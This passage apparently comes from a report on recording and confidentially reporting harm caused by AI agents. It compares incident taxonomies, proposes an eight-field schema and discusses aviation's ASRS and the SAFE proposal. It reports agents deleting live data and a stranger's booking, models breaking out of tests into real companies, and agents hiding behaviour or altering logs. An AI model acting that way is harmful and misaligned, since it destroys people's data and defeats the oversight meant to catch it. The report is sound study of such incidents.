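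The US order also depends on a short list of companies, 106 in May 2026, that know they have to report. Far more organisations deploy agents, their number changes constantly, and one event may involve several companies. After the PocketOS deletion, the duty to report could have fallen on Anthropic, Cursor's maker, Railway or PocketOS itself. Assigning the duty to developers would keep the list short, but a developer may never hear about harm at a customer's company.

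A pump has a labelled purpose, and a car's designers specify its functions years before anyone drives it. ISO 21448 relies on having that specification to compare with what happens on the road. Much of an agent's specification, however, comes from the instructions its user writes for each task. A car's developer can test for road signs that the designers forgot, but an agent's developer cannot review every customer's definition of an unused account.

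People also agree that a crash is bad, but they may disagree about whether a customer-retention agent does harm by making it tiresome to cancel. An outcome can trigger a report only if somebody has decided beforehand that it counts as harm, and the company using the agent may be the last to accept that it does.

The approach should transfer best to losses that are sudden and easy to recognise. A rule covering any loss of live data or personal files while an agent could delete them would have caught the Lemos, Prisma, DataTalks.Club, PocketOS, Replit and Shumer cases. Nobody would first have had to decide whether the agent had obeyed. The rule would have missed the case of the gym member who lost a place in a class.

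## What should a record contain?

Lemos's emptied tables and Shumer's deleted files had different causes and need different remedies, but a rule covering every loss of live data would treat them alike. Readers can tell the two losses apart only if the records describe each agent's instructions, actions and permissions.

Researchers have built several taxonomies for sorting incidents into categories. The 212 deleted accounts are a simple test of each one. The agent correctly followed its instruction and still caused harm, so a taxonomy passes if it has a category for that combination.

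### Where existing taxonomies put the deleted accounts

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy in the AI Incident Database describes an incident by the system's goal, its technology and the likely technical cause of its failure. For the deleted accounts, someone classifying the incident could fill in the goal and the technology, but would have to invent a technical failure or leave the cause blank. A later reader might think the blank meant that nobody knew the cause.

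The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, starts from the harm instead. Its report *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines AI harm as harm or potential harm, to somebody or something, that is directly linked to an AI system's behaviour. The link is direct if the harm would not have happened had the system behaved differently. CSET doesn't count a 2017 crash in Delhi, where a driverless metro train hit a wall, because staff had not set the brakes after a maintenance check. It does count the death of a pedestrian hit by a self-driving Uber in Arizona in 2018, because the car's model was poor at classifying jaywalkers as pedestrians.

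Hoffmann and Frase also write that a system can have harmful consequences even when it functions as expected and people operate it as intended, so the deleted accounts would qualify. But the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, which present selected results from CSET's coding, have no field for whether a system did what somebody told it to do. The closest field is autonomy, which has three levels: no human oversight, a human who watches and can override the system, and a human who decides whether to act on its suggestions.

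A later CSET paper, *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), comes much closer. It identifies six ways in which AI leads to harm. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. Three are unintentional: AI failures, failures of human oversight, and "integration harm". Integration harm comes from a system that functions as intended, without misuse or attack, in a setting that doesn't suit it.

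One of Hoffmann's examples is a Starbucks scheduling program that matched employees' shifts to predicted customer numbers, as the company wanted, but gave workers short notice and widely varying hours. Another is ShotSpotter, a gunfire detection system that Chicago's police introduced in 2016. It led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before, and officers took longer to reach people who had called 911. Even if every alert had been correct, the extra dispatches would have kept officers from other emergencies.

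Integration harm is thus a real category for correct actions that cause harm, and the deleted accounts would fit it reasonably well. But it is broad enough to cover a faulty rule, a mislabelled database and harm that the deployer was happy for others to bear, although each needs a different remedy. It also describes the choice to use a system in a particular setting, whereas an agent might complete 10,000 tasks there without trouble and cause harm on the next because of how that task was worded.

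Integration harm is also hard to distinguish from harm by design, because outsiders seldom know what a company intended. Hoffmann assumes that harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary. The customer-retention agent from the first section would therefore count as integration harm unless evidence, such as a company memo, showed that the company intended to make cancelling tiresome.

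In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures, more than to any other mechanism. This doesn't show that failures cause most AI harm, because the database relies on journalism, which Hoffmann warns may underrepresent integration harm.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's simpler causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The account deletion and the loss of Shumer's files would both be unintentional outcomes that an AI caused after deployment. The OECD's 2025 reporting framework has 29 criteria, including the type of harm, the people affected, the industry and the system's task. These could describe the deletion in some detail, but the 180-day rule, and whether the agent applied it correctly, would probably appear only in the free-text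 description.

Wang and colleagues built their taxonomy specifically for agents, screening 950 candidate records and sorting the 695 they kept into 12 kinds of breakdown between agents and people. The most common, with 261 incidents, is "boundary violation", in which an agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. The account-deleting agent did not go beyond what its user had knowingly delegated. "No effective repair" fits the employee whose files are gone, but it describes what happened after the deletion. The categories are still useful for recording whether people could see, stop or undo an agent's action.

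### Judging the use instead of the system

In Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook, coders decide whether harm arose from the use the provider intended or from misuse. They must base this decision on the use that led to the harm, "not on whether the system worked". Harm is "within purpose" if somebody was using the system for what it is evidently for, even if errors, bias or design caused the harm. Misuse includes using a system for a harmful end, even when the system works as designed.

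This rule separates misuse from other incidents without requiring a defect. But it puts harmful successes and malfunctions in the same within-purpose group, which would include both the 212 accounts and Shumer's files. The rule also uses the provider's purpose, not the user's. A general-purpose agent is meant to carry out computer tasks, so almost any honest instruction would count as within its purpose.

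Another rule in the same codebook would be more misleading. When coders choose the type of risk, they put wrong actions, including "an agent deleting files", under lack of capability or robustness. The codebook defines this category as a system failing at its task or behaving unreliably. It makes no exception for deletions that somebody ordered.

Allmendinger and colleagues don't report how many of their 9,001 incidents were within purpose, but their public dataset includes the labels. The within-purpose and unclear cases together would give a rough upper limit on the number of harmful successes.

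| Scheme | Likely label for the 212 accounts | Separate category for a correct action that caused harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Goals, Methods and Failures | A goal and a technology, with no technical failure to name | No |
| CSET harm framework | AI harm, including financial loss | No, though such cases qualify |
| CSET's six mechanisms | Integration harm | Yes, but a broad one |
| MIT causal taxonomy | AI, unintentional, after deployment | No |
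| OECD's 29 criteria | Type of harm, industry and task, with the rest in free text | No |
| Wang and colleagues | No effective repair | No |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | Within purpose; lack of capability or robustness | No |

### A schema with eight fields

The schema below draws on these taxonomies and the cases in earlier sections. No database uses it, and nobody has tested it. It could supplement a database's existing fields for dates, companies and types of harm.

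| Field | What to record | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The wording, including standing rules and later changes | Messages to the agent, its system prompt |
| Fidelity | Whether the actions matched the letter of the instruction, and whether they matched its evident purpose | Record of actions, and what the agent could see |
| Authority | Whether the instructing person permitted the action, and whether that person had the right to | Permissions, credentials, approvals, ownership |
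| Setting | What the agent was told about its surroundings, and whether it was true | Messages and settings files, checked against the real system |
| Wanted result | What the instructing person wanted, and whether they got it | Plans and messages from before the harm |
| Harmed parties | The instructing person, the deployer or third parties | Complaints, invoices, support requests |
| Reversibility | Whether anybody could undo the harm, and how long it took | Backups and restoration records |
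| Missing safeguard | What could have prevented or limited the harm | Tool documentation, approval records |

Every field also needs an "unknown" option. A blank, like those in the Agent Incident Registry's field for tool access, can mean that the sources lacked the information or that nobody looked for it. "Unknown" should mean that a coder looked and could not tell. Under a good rule in Allmendinger and colleagues' codebook, coders must support each label with a word-for-word quotation from a source and may not fill gaps from general knowledge.

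The record has no box for "harmful success" because software can work it out from the other answers. The loose definition requires a "yes" to the questions about letter and authority, and the strict definition also requires a "yes" to the question about purpose. If a required answer is unknown and none is "no", the case stays undecided. A researcher who prefers another definition can recount the cases without rereading them.

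The safeguard field should record whether a safeguard was absent, skipped or ineffective. Hoffmann describes a company that used voice recognition to look for cheating in an English test for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Two staff members had to agree before a result became invalid. The software flagged 97% of recordings over three years, an obvious sign of trouble, yet the reviewers classified more than half of the flagged tests as invalid. The government cancelled visas and began deportations. A record that listed just "human review" as a safeguard would make this process sound much safer than it was.

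### Four subtypes

The same answers separate four kinds of harmful success:

- **Faulty instruction:** the agent applies a rule that doesn't pick out what the instructing person wanted. The 180-day definition of an unused account is an example.
- **False premise:** the action would have been harmless if the information about the setting had been true, as with the address in Lemos's project.
- **Harm to third parties:** the instructing person gets the wanted result and somebody else bears the cost, as when an agent retains customers by making it tiresome to cancel.
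- **Accumulated harm:** every action is acceptable by itself, but together they do damage.

A case can belong to more than one subtype. For example, the case of the deleted accounts involved both a faulty instruction and third parties, the company's suppliers.

Harm that accumulates across many agents is the hardest to record. Suppose 3,000 patients each tell an agent to check a clinic's website once a minute for a cancelled appointment. No agent makes an unreasonable number of requests, but together they make 50 a second, and the booking page stops loading. Each agent's log shows only that it followed instructions and visited a public page, while the damage appears in the clinic's server records. If an editor opened a separate record for each agent, none of the 3,000 would show clear harm. The record has to cover the whole group and include the number of agents and the period.

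In a single system of several agents, an incident can also arise from the way the components interact, even when each one performs as expected (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, *Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026). An investigator who tested the components one at a time would find nothing wrong.

Each subtype also suggests who could prevent a repeat. The company can rewrite its definition of an unused account, and whoever maintains the project's settings can correct the address. The clinic could have limited automated requests or offered to notify patients when a place became free, but none of the 3,000 patients could have kept the booking page working by giving a better instruction.

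### What investigators need to see

The framework that Ezell and colleagues propose for analysing agent incidents already includes most of the evidence in the schema. They group causes into three kinds. System factors come from the agent's development and include its training data, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), and the software that connects the model to its tools. Contextual factors come from the particular use and include the task, the tools and the available information. Cognitive errors are flaws in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

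Ezell and colleagues define cognitive errors as flaws that make the agent fail at its intended task. A harmful success in the strict sense may therefore involve no cognitive error, and an investigator would look for its causes mainly in the context. In a case that meets only the loose definition, the agent has usually misunderstood something too. The framework was not designed to separate these cases, but it can if investigators leave the cognitive category empty when they find no such error.

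Ezell and colleagues would give investigators activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools to help them find out which factors mattered. Logs are the best source for the instruction, but they need to include everything the agent received, because a standing rule may matter more than the last message. They also need to go back far enough to include instructions the agent later lost, as in the case of Summer Yue's emails.

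An agent's written reasoning can show how it understood the instruction. Suppose the account-deleting agent wrote, "supplier-payments looks active, but the rule only counts sign-ins." An investigator would know that it had noticed the conflict and followed the rule's wording anyway. If the reasoning contained no such sentence, the agent might still have noticed the conflict. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising a model for its reasoning during training led it to hide unwanted behaviour.

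To assess an agent's authority, investigators need to know what it could do as well as what it did. Pustozerova and colleagues consulted 23 experts on how to report attacks on agents and list 17 things to document. These include the tools available to the agent and those it used, the autonomy its design allowed and the autonomy it exercised, the identity under which it acted, and the chain of delegation from the person or agent that started the task. With these details, an investigator could see that the PocketOS agent had used a credential meant for web domains to delete a storage volume.

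The proposal is mainly for security incidents, but Pustozerova and colleagues recognise that an agent can "faithfully execute dangerous instructions from a trusted, authenticated user". Whether this counts as a security incident depends on which threats the organisation has decided to consider. Their list would be useful either way because it describes the agent in detail, but it doesn't cover the harm, so the fields for harmed parties and reversibility would have to come from other sources.

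Evidence of the true setting is also usually outside the agent's logs. The log of Lemos's agent might show that it connected to the address labelled as the test database, but only the database service's configuration would show that live data was there. For the wanted result, a work ticket or a list of completion criteria from before the event is better evidence than an interview afterwards, because almost anybody will say after a loss that they wanted something else.

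Some logs are also too detailed to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a web-browsing agent whose log may record a click on a region of the page when the investigator needs to know that the click approved something. Nobody may be able to find the decisive action in a log of 4,000 clicks. Whether the harm can be reversed can change after the first report, as it did for PocketOS, so an entry in the reversibility field needs a date.

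### Keeping evidence without publishing it

The EU's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months once its main rules for those systems start to apply in December 2027. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short for an attack that develops gradually. They add that the Act doesn't prescribe fields for tool calls, delegation or changes to an agent's memory, so a company could comply and still lack the evidence it needs to reconstruct an incident.

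Harmful successes can also go unnoticed for a long time. The suppliers would notice missing payments after a month, while the log still existed. But the employee on sick leave might return after nine months to find the files gone, and by then a company that kept only the legal minimum could have deleted the log. An affordable compromise would be to keep full logs for six months and a short list of irreversible actions, with the instructions behind them, for several years. The company should store both where the agent can't change them, since Pustozerova and colleagues note that a compromised agent might alter its logs to hide what it did.

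Keeping logs for longer increases the risk to privacy. An agent's logs can contain customers' names, private emails, medical details and working passwords, all of which an intruder could steal. European data protection law also requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need.

It is most useful to distinguish the evidence a company keeps from the information it discloses. Ezell and colleagues make separate recommendations for what an incident report should include and what companies should retain for investigators who ask. The eight answers and a paraphrase of the instruction could be public, while the company or an investigator kept the original messages. For example, the public record should list what a credential allowed, but it doesn't need to include the credential itself.

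Pustozerova and colleagues go further and suggest that standard reports avoid narrative text altogether. They prefer categories broad enough to contain many incidents, so that no combination of answers identifies one organisation. "Agent cancelled appointments at a fertility clinic in a town of 9,000 people" would identify the clinic, so a record might contain only "agent changed bookings at a health service". But another clinic may not learn enough from that to check its own system.

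Records of harmful successes should keep some narrative, because the wording of the instruction is often the problem. A paraphrase can often preserve the lesson without exposing anyone. For example, an instruction paraphrased as "Delete accounts with no sign-in for 180 days" could have come from thousands of companies.

Trade secrets are harder to protect when the harmful instruction is valuable, such as a rule for setting prices. A company could withhold the formula but disclose that its agent raised prices whenever a competitor ran out of stock. An attacker could also cause an incident at another organisation just so that the mandatory report reveals confidential information, as Pustozerova and colleagues describe. Requiring more detail in public reports makes this attack more attractive.

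### Two cases in full

Lemos's database and the gym waiting list show how the schema works with incomplete public evidence.

| Field | Lemos's database | Gym waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Generate made-up data for local testing; full wording unknown | Bird asked whether the agent could move him to the top of the list |
| Fidelity to the letter | Yes: running tests is a common step in this work | Unknown: the words could be a question or a request |
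| Fidelity to the purpose | Unknown: it depends on what the agent could see about the address | No: a competent reader would not cancel a stranger's booking |
| Permission from the instructing person | Yes: the agent had access and broke no explicit order | No: Bird had not approved the removal |
| Instructing person's right to permit it | Yes: it was his project | No: the booking belonged to another member |
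| Setting | The project labelled the address as a test database; false | Unknown |
| Wanted result | Test data, with the live data untouched; no | A better place on the list; partly, since he moved from fourth to third |
| Harmed parties | Lemos; any effect on his users is unknown | A third party, the member who lost a place |
| Reversibility | Unknown | The agent could not undo it; whether the gym did is unknown |
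| Missing safeguard | A check that the database was disposable before wiping it | A check on who was cancelling, and approval before changing another person's booking |
| Outcome | Passes the loose definition; strict definition undecided; false premise | Fails both definitions |

Knowing whether the agent displayed the database's full address before running the tests could settle Lemos's case. If it did, it could have seen that the database was online, and a coder might reasonably answer "no" to the question about purpose. If a label such as "TEST_DATABASE" hid the address, the answer would more likely be "yes", and the case would pass the strict definition.

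More evidence about Bird's wording would not change the result for the gym, but the record is still worth having. Wang and colleagues use the case as an example of "no effective repair". Under the schema, the record also includes that the harm fell on an outsider and that the booking system lacked a basic check, which other gyms may want to know.

### Testing whether coders agree

A schema is of little use if two people answer its questions differently for the same record. Suppose two coders independently read 40 records and decide whether each agent followed its instruction literally. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume every record has enough evidence for a yes or no.

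| | Second coder: yes | Second coder: no |
|---|---|---|
| First coder: yes | 12 | 4 |
| First coder: no | 4 | 20 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 records, or 0.80. Some of that agreement could be luck. Each coder answers "yes" for 16 records, or 0.40 of them. If they gave those answers at random, both would say yes 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16 of the time and no 0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36 of the time, so they would agree on 0.52 of the records by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders filled:

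kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A score of 0.58 is moderate on this scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It is good enough for a first trial but not for firm conclusions. Wang and colleagues reached between 0.74 and 0.93 for their 12 kinds of breakdown. Allmendinger and colleagues' two coding models scored 0.73 to 0.80 on where in a system the harm arose, but the paper gives no separate figure for the intended-purpose rule.

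The result is also imprecise because it comes from only 40 records. A standard approximation gives a range of about 0.33 to 0.84 for the true value. Wang and colleagues had both coders read 139 incidents, and a sample of that size would narrow the range to about 0.44 to 0.72.

The choice of records also matters. Suppose two coders each find two harmful successes among 40 records, but they choose different ones and agree that the other 36 don't qualify. Their agreement is 0.90, but kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A random sample could easily produce this result because clear harmful successes are rare in the databases. The researchers should include plenty of likely and borderline cases, then test the schema separately on a random sample.

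They should also report how often the coders answer "unknown". If two coders both answer "unknown" for 60 of 100 records, they agree that the sources are weak, but that is little evidence that they would agree on fidelity if they had the logs.

### Is fidelity too subjective to code?

A critic might say that no amount of testing will help, because whether an agent met the "evident purpose" of an instruction is a matter of opinion. People already disagree about how much common sense to expect of an agent. Companies also have an interest in the answer, since a developer may prefer to blame a bad instruction for what the customer may prefer to call a malfunction.

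CSET's coders had similar difficulty with harm. Hoffmann and Frase report that the coders disagreed more often about intangible harm, such as distress, than about injuries or financial loss. In October 2020, an automatic camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the viewers, and others might say the referee suffered real distress. CSET separated tangible from intangible harm. For its own coding, it chose three types of intangible harm that coders could assess fairly reliably.

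The schema takes the same approach by asking separately about the letter and the purpose of an instruction. Whether an agent followed the letter is often easy to check. Ezell and colleagues contrast a request for a "concise" summary, which is open to interpretation, with a request for a three-sentence summary, which anyone can check by counting. If coders agree well on the letter but poorly on the purpose, researchers can still rely on the count of cases under the loose definition.

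Coders may agree more often about an instruction's purpose if they don't yet know what harm followed. Once they have read that the suppliers went unpaid, the payment account's importance seems obvious. They could first see only the instruction and the information available to the agent, decide whether a competent administrator would have stopped to ask, and then read about the harm. This would take more of an editor's time, because someone other than the coders has to prepare the version that leaves out the harm.

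Wang and colleagues' results suggest that coders can judge purpose fairly consistently. To identify a boundary violation, coders have to decide what the user thought they had delegated, which is close to judging purpose. But the same two researchers wrote the definitions, revised them over more than sixteen rounds and did the coding, so new coders would probably agree less at first.

If coders still often disagree about purpose, a database can publish both coders' answers, along with the instruction and what the agent could see. Readers could then see the disagreement and judge the purpose for themselves. The record should also identify who supplied the evidence, since a developer and a customer may select log entries that support different answers.

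## Would confidential reporting on the aviation model work for AI agents?

An editor can fill in the eight fields only if a witness describes the event honestly, and people seldom volunteer their own mistakes publicly. US aviation has a confidential reporting scheme, where the body that receives a report knows who sent it but removes identities before sharing the lesson. Pilots, controllers and mechanics have sent the scheme more than 2.3 million reports in 50 years, and several groups want a similar one for AI.

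### A warning that stayed inside one airline

In December 1974, a TWA crew misunderstood the controllers and flew their Boeing 727 into a mountain near Dulles. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew on the same approach had misunderstood them in the same way and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

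The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Pilots had reason not to report to it, because the FAA can also fine them and suspend their certificates. According to the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the agency decided it would get more information if NASA received and analysed the reports. NASA had researchers who studied human error, and it had no power to punish pilots. It opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) on 15 April 1976 with FAA funding.

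### From a misheard clearance to a published lesson

In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, describes filing a report after he clipped a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport. A controller had told him to remain clear of the airspace, but another radio call covered part of the message. He entered believing he had clearance, and nothing serious happened.

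A pilot reporting an incident fills in a form about the aircraft, the weather and the airspace, then tells the story in free text. The pilot's name and telephone number go on a separate strip, so that an analyst can call with questions. According to Hooey (2021), in *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*, two experts then screen every report for urgent dangers within three days. Staff match each report with any others about the same event, since the controller may have filed one too. Analysts then code the report and remove names, companies and other identifying details, sometimes making the date and time less exact.

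NASA stamps the strip, returns it to the pilot as a receipt, and keeps no copy. The analysts are active or retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics, and NASA doesn't let them work for the FAA or an airline at the same time. The FAA says nobody has breached the scheme's confidentiality while NASA has run it.

If a report points to a fixable danger, NASA alerts the organisation responsible. Other reports appear in *CALLBACK*, a free monthly bulletin, or in a public database. A story like Accascina's can therefore reach pilots at every airline without naming him.

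ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, though it received 8,846 in February 2026. Of those, 4,695 came from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. NASA issued 36 alerts that month.

### What the reporter gets in return

The FAA promises not to use ASRS reports in enforcement, except for information about crimes and accidents. It may still learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller. In that case it can make a formal finding against the pilot, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if four conditions hold:

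- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It involved no crime or accident, and didn't reveal that the person lacks the qualifications or competence for the job.
- No FAA enforcement action has found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they knew or should have known about it.

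This waiver covers only FAA penalties, so an employer can still discipline the pilot and a passenger can still sue. Reports of crimes and accidents get no protection, and NASA forwards them to the authorities with the reporter's name. In US aviation, an accident means that somebody died or was seriously injured, or that the aircraft was substantially damaged. ASRS would have accepted a report from the United crew that missed the mountain, but not a report of the TWA crash. This exclusion would be a problem for a copy of ASRS for agents, because a harmful success always involves actual harm.

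The word "inadvertent" is another problem. In *Ferguson v. NTSB* (1982), which Rotor & Wing International says was long the "gold standard" for interpreting the word, a federal appeals court held that an inadvertent act is not the result of a purposeful choice. In the court's example, someone who turns suddenly and spills a cup of coffee has acted inadvertently, but someone who sets the cup on the edge of a table has not, even if they didn't want it to fall. The administrator who ordered the deletion of the unused accounts made a purposeful choice, though they wanted no harm. A scheme that copied the FAA's wording could therefore deny protection to the people best able to describe a harmful success.

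### A situation, not a defect

Accascina didn't have to identify a fault, and there wasn't one. The controller gave the right instruction, and the pilot reasonably interpreted the words he could hear. The lesson is that "you are cleared" and "remain clear" are easy to confuse when part of the message is missing.

Many aviation reports have little to do with faulty aircraft. Of NASA's 36 alerts in February, 5 concerned aircraft or their equipment, while 13 concerned an airport's facilities or procedures. In the Air Charter Safety Foundation's separate voluntary programme, airframe problems contributed to about 7% of reports and engine problems to less than 1%, according to AIN (2025).

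The administrator could report the deleted accounts in the same way: "Our rule counts an account as unused after 180 days without a sign-in. An agent applied the rule and deleted the account we use to pay suppliers, because the payment program connects with a stored key instead of signing in." A reader at another company could check for stored keys the same day.

Voluntary reports are much less useful for measuring how often something happens. *ASRS Database Online* warns that NASA doesn't verify the reports. Even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. Some people report mainly to protect themselves, and others have never heard of the scheme. The FAA therefore advises against using ASRS data to determine distributions or trends.

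The charter programme had this difficulty in 2025, when monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. The foundation thought winter weather and holiday traffic might have raised the January figure, or that flying might have become safer. It also warned that staff might be reporting less. For the same reason, a confidential scheme for agents couldn't show whether harmful successes account for half of all harm by agents or a tenth.

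### What other industries have done

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) compare reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They call the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the "gold standard" among voluntary schemes not run by a regulator. Few schemes in these industries are used both to learn from an event and to hold somebody responsible for it, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. Regulators usually run the mandatory schemes, while agencies without enforcement powers tend to run the ones meant for learning, and aviation has both kinds.

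Regulators can still be the right recipients for some reports. Wei and Heim cite evidence that products become safer when the public can report to a regulator, especially one that can act on the reports. But regulators may avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad.

Pesticides are the closest of the nine to agents in how knowledge of an incident is scattered. Farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories each know part of what happened, so US agencies collect information from all of them. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be just as scattered and suggest separate schemes or forms for different groups. In the account story, the administrator knew the rule and a payment engineer probably knew about the stored key, but the suppliers knew only that their money hadn't arrived.

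In 2021, Hooey counted 12 other countries with schemes similar to ASRS. NASA also runs one for US railways, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System, and says healthcare, firefighting, construction and cybersecurity are among the professions that have followed the ASRS model. Adoption is only weak evidence that the model works elsewhere. NASA concedes that even in aviation, nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented. But ASRS has contributed to changes in practice, such as the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule against unnecessary conversation at critical stages of a flight.

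The rail scheme shows how an attempt to copy the aviation model can stall. It protects only employees whose railway has joined. After a train carrying chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023, the largest US freight railways promised to join, but a year later most of them had not. One obstacle was that the railways wanted to keep the right to discipline some of the workers who reported. A scheme for AI agents could meet the same obstacle, because an administrator who deleted the wrong accounts probably has more to fear from an employer than from a regulator.

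### Proposals for a government hub

*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024) proposed a voluntary US reporting hub modelled partly on ASRS. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets standards but doesn't regulate companies, would probably run it, at a cost of $10 million to $25 million a year. People could reveal their identity only to the hub's staff. Because the hub would start from the OECD's definitions, it could accept reports of hazards and of harm from systems that worked. Contributors might get earlier or fuller access to other people's reports, which would appeal even to those who face no penalty.

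Robusto's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* argues that a hub created by law could offer stronger guarantees of confidentiality than today's databases. Members of Congress introduced two related bills in 2024. The Secure AI Act would have set up a public database of AI safety and security incidents. The other bill, which a House committee approved, would have required a report on creating one. In November 2025, Wei and Heim still described federal incident reporting as something policymakers were proposing or considering.

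### The Shared AI Findings Exchange

Industry has since produced its own proposal. On 4 August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). The chipmaker Nvidia had launched the alliance, a group of more than 120 organisations, a week earlier. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat wrote the first version of the draft. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites ASRS as an example of what safety-critical industries have learned. The draft appeared shortly after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken out of tests and into real companies, including Hugging Face.

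According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents*, members would agree to report certain near misses and any event in which an AI system:

- accesses or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- continues to probe a live target after its operator suspects that it has no authorisation

Axios and Cybersecurity Dive give the draft's deadlines:

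| Deadline | What the member would do |
|---|---|
| As soon as possible | Notify affected organisations |
| 72 hours | Notify customers of a credible exposure of their data |
| Four business days | Send SAFE a confidential first report |
| 30 days | Publish a preliminary factual report, when appropriate |
| 90 days | Report on progress with remedies |

Members would also preserve the agent's prompts, tool calls, permissions, credentials, approval records and a full timeline. These records cover much of the evidence required by the eight-field schema. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026) reports that reviewers would also examine the setup around the model, for example whether a cloud or tool supplier had undermined a control the member relied on.

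SAFE resembles ASRS less than its sponsors suggest. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a way to analyse "flight accidents", which ASRS excludes. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, told Axios that the software around an agent is like a flight recorder and could help experts investigate incidents. But the FAA says that nobody investigates ASRS reports unless they lead to an alert. SAFE is closer to accident investigation because it has a fixed list of events, deadlines and preserved evidence. Detailed evidence would make its findings more reliable than those based on a pilot's memory, but a company would probably consult its lawyers before handing over so much.

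On 2 September 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance moved from Nvidia to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects. SAFE remained a proposal, which the alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* listed as a current request for comments. The Stack reported that Microsoft and Mistral belonged to the alliance but OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said his company had not joined because of concerns that people could use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, as weapons.

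### Would SAFE accept a harmful success?

The list of reportable events can be applied to cases from earlier sections, assuming that the deployer had joined SAFE.

| Case | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The 212 deleted accounts | Probably not | The agent changed only the company's own accounts, with permission |
| Lemos's database | Probably not | The database belonged to his own project |
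| 3,000 agents checking a clinic's website | Probably not | Each agent visited a public page |
| Saved passwords | Probably | Working passwords and keys became public |
| Gym waiting list | Yes | The agent cancelled a stranger's booking without authorisation |
| Anthropic's tests | Yes | The models entered real companies' systems |

Most of the listed events involve an agent that lacked authority, but in a harmful success the agent had authority. The saved passwords probably qualify only because a breach of confidential information counts separately.

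Some descriptions of SAFE are broader. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) mentions "agent misbehavior" and "operational near misses", and the Linux Foundation writes about operating assumptions that break down. The belief that nobody needs an account after 180 days without a sign-in is an operating assumption, so a sympathetic reviewer might accept the case. The draft also states that "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable", so members would not have to argue about whether an agent meant to do something.

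The argument for SAFE applies to harmful successes at least as well as to break-ins. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who points out that there is no patch to issue when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have reached. There is also no patch to issue when the harm comes from how another company defines an unused account.

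The alliance could close the gap by adding one event to the list, such as serious loss or disruption after an action the agent was authorized to take. It would also need to consider different remedies. The draft's suggestions for unintended access include lists of permitted targets and automatic stops when an agent's scope is uncertain. Neither would have protected the suppliers, because the payment account was a permitted target and nobody doubted the agent's scope.

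### Neutrality, secrecy and immunity

Accascina supports SAFE but objects that the draft includes no equivalent of NASA. Governments and standards bodies could take part only as "non-controlling observers". He published his article in August, before the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation. SAFE's supporters can now argue that no single vendor would control the findings, but this only partly answers his objection, because the foundation is not a public institution and companies fund much of its work. He wants bodies such as the OECD to help define SAFE's categories and distribute its lessons, but he doesn't ask for governments to run it or see confidential reports.

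He also worries that members will keep the lessons to themselves. The sponsors say that SAFE could publish tests, detection rules and other guidance "where appropriate", so what gets published depends largely on who decides what is appropriate. Accascina would keep reports confidential and make lessons public by default. The company involved could correct errors and point out risks, but it could not decide alone whether to publish.

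SAFE offers no immunity. The company newsletter TinyFish argues that a plaintiff's lawyer could demand the logs that a member had preserved for SAFE. When Axios raised the lack of legal protection, Nvidia's Julien Soriano replied that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. That is encouraging, but commenting on a draft is much less risky than reporting a real incident. As a private group, the alliance also can't grant immunity from regulators or courts, whereas the FAA can waive fines because it imposes them.

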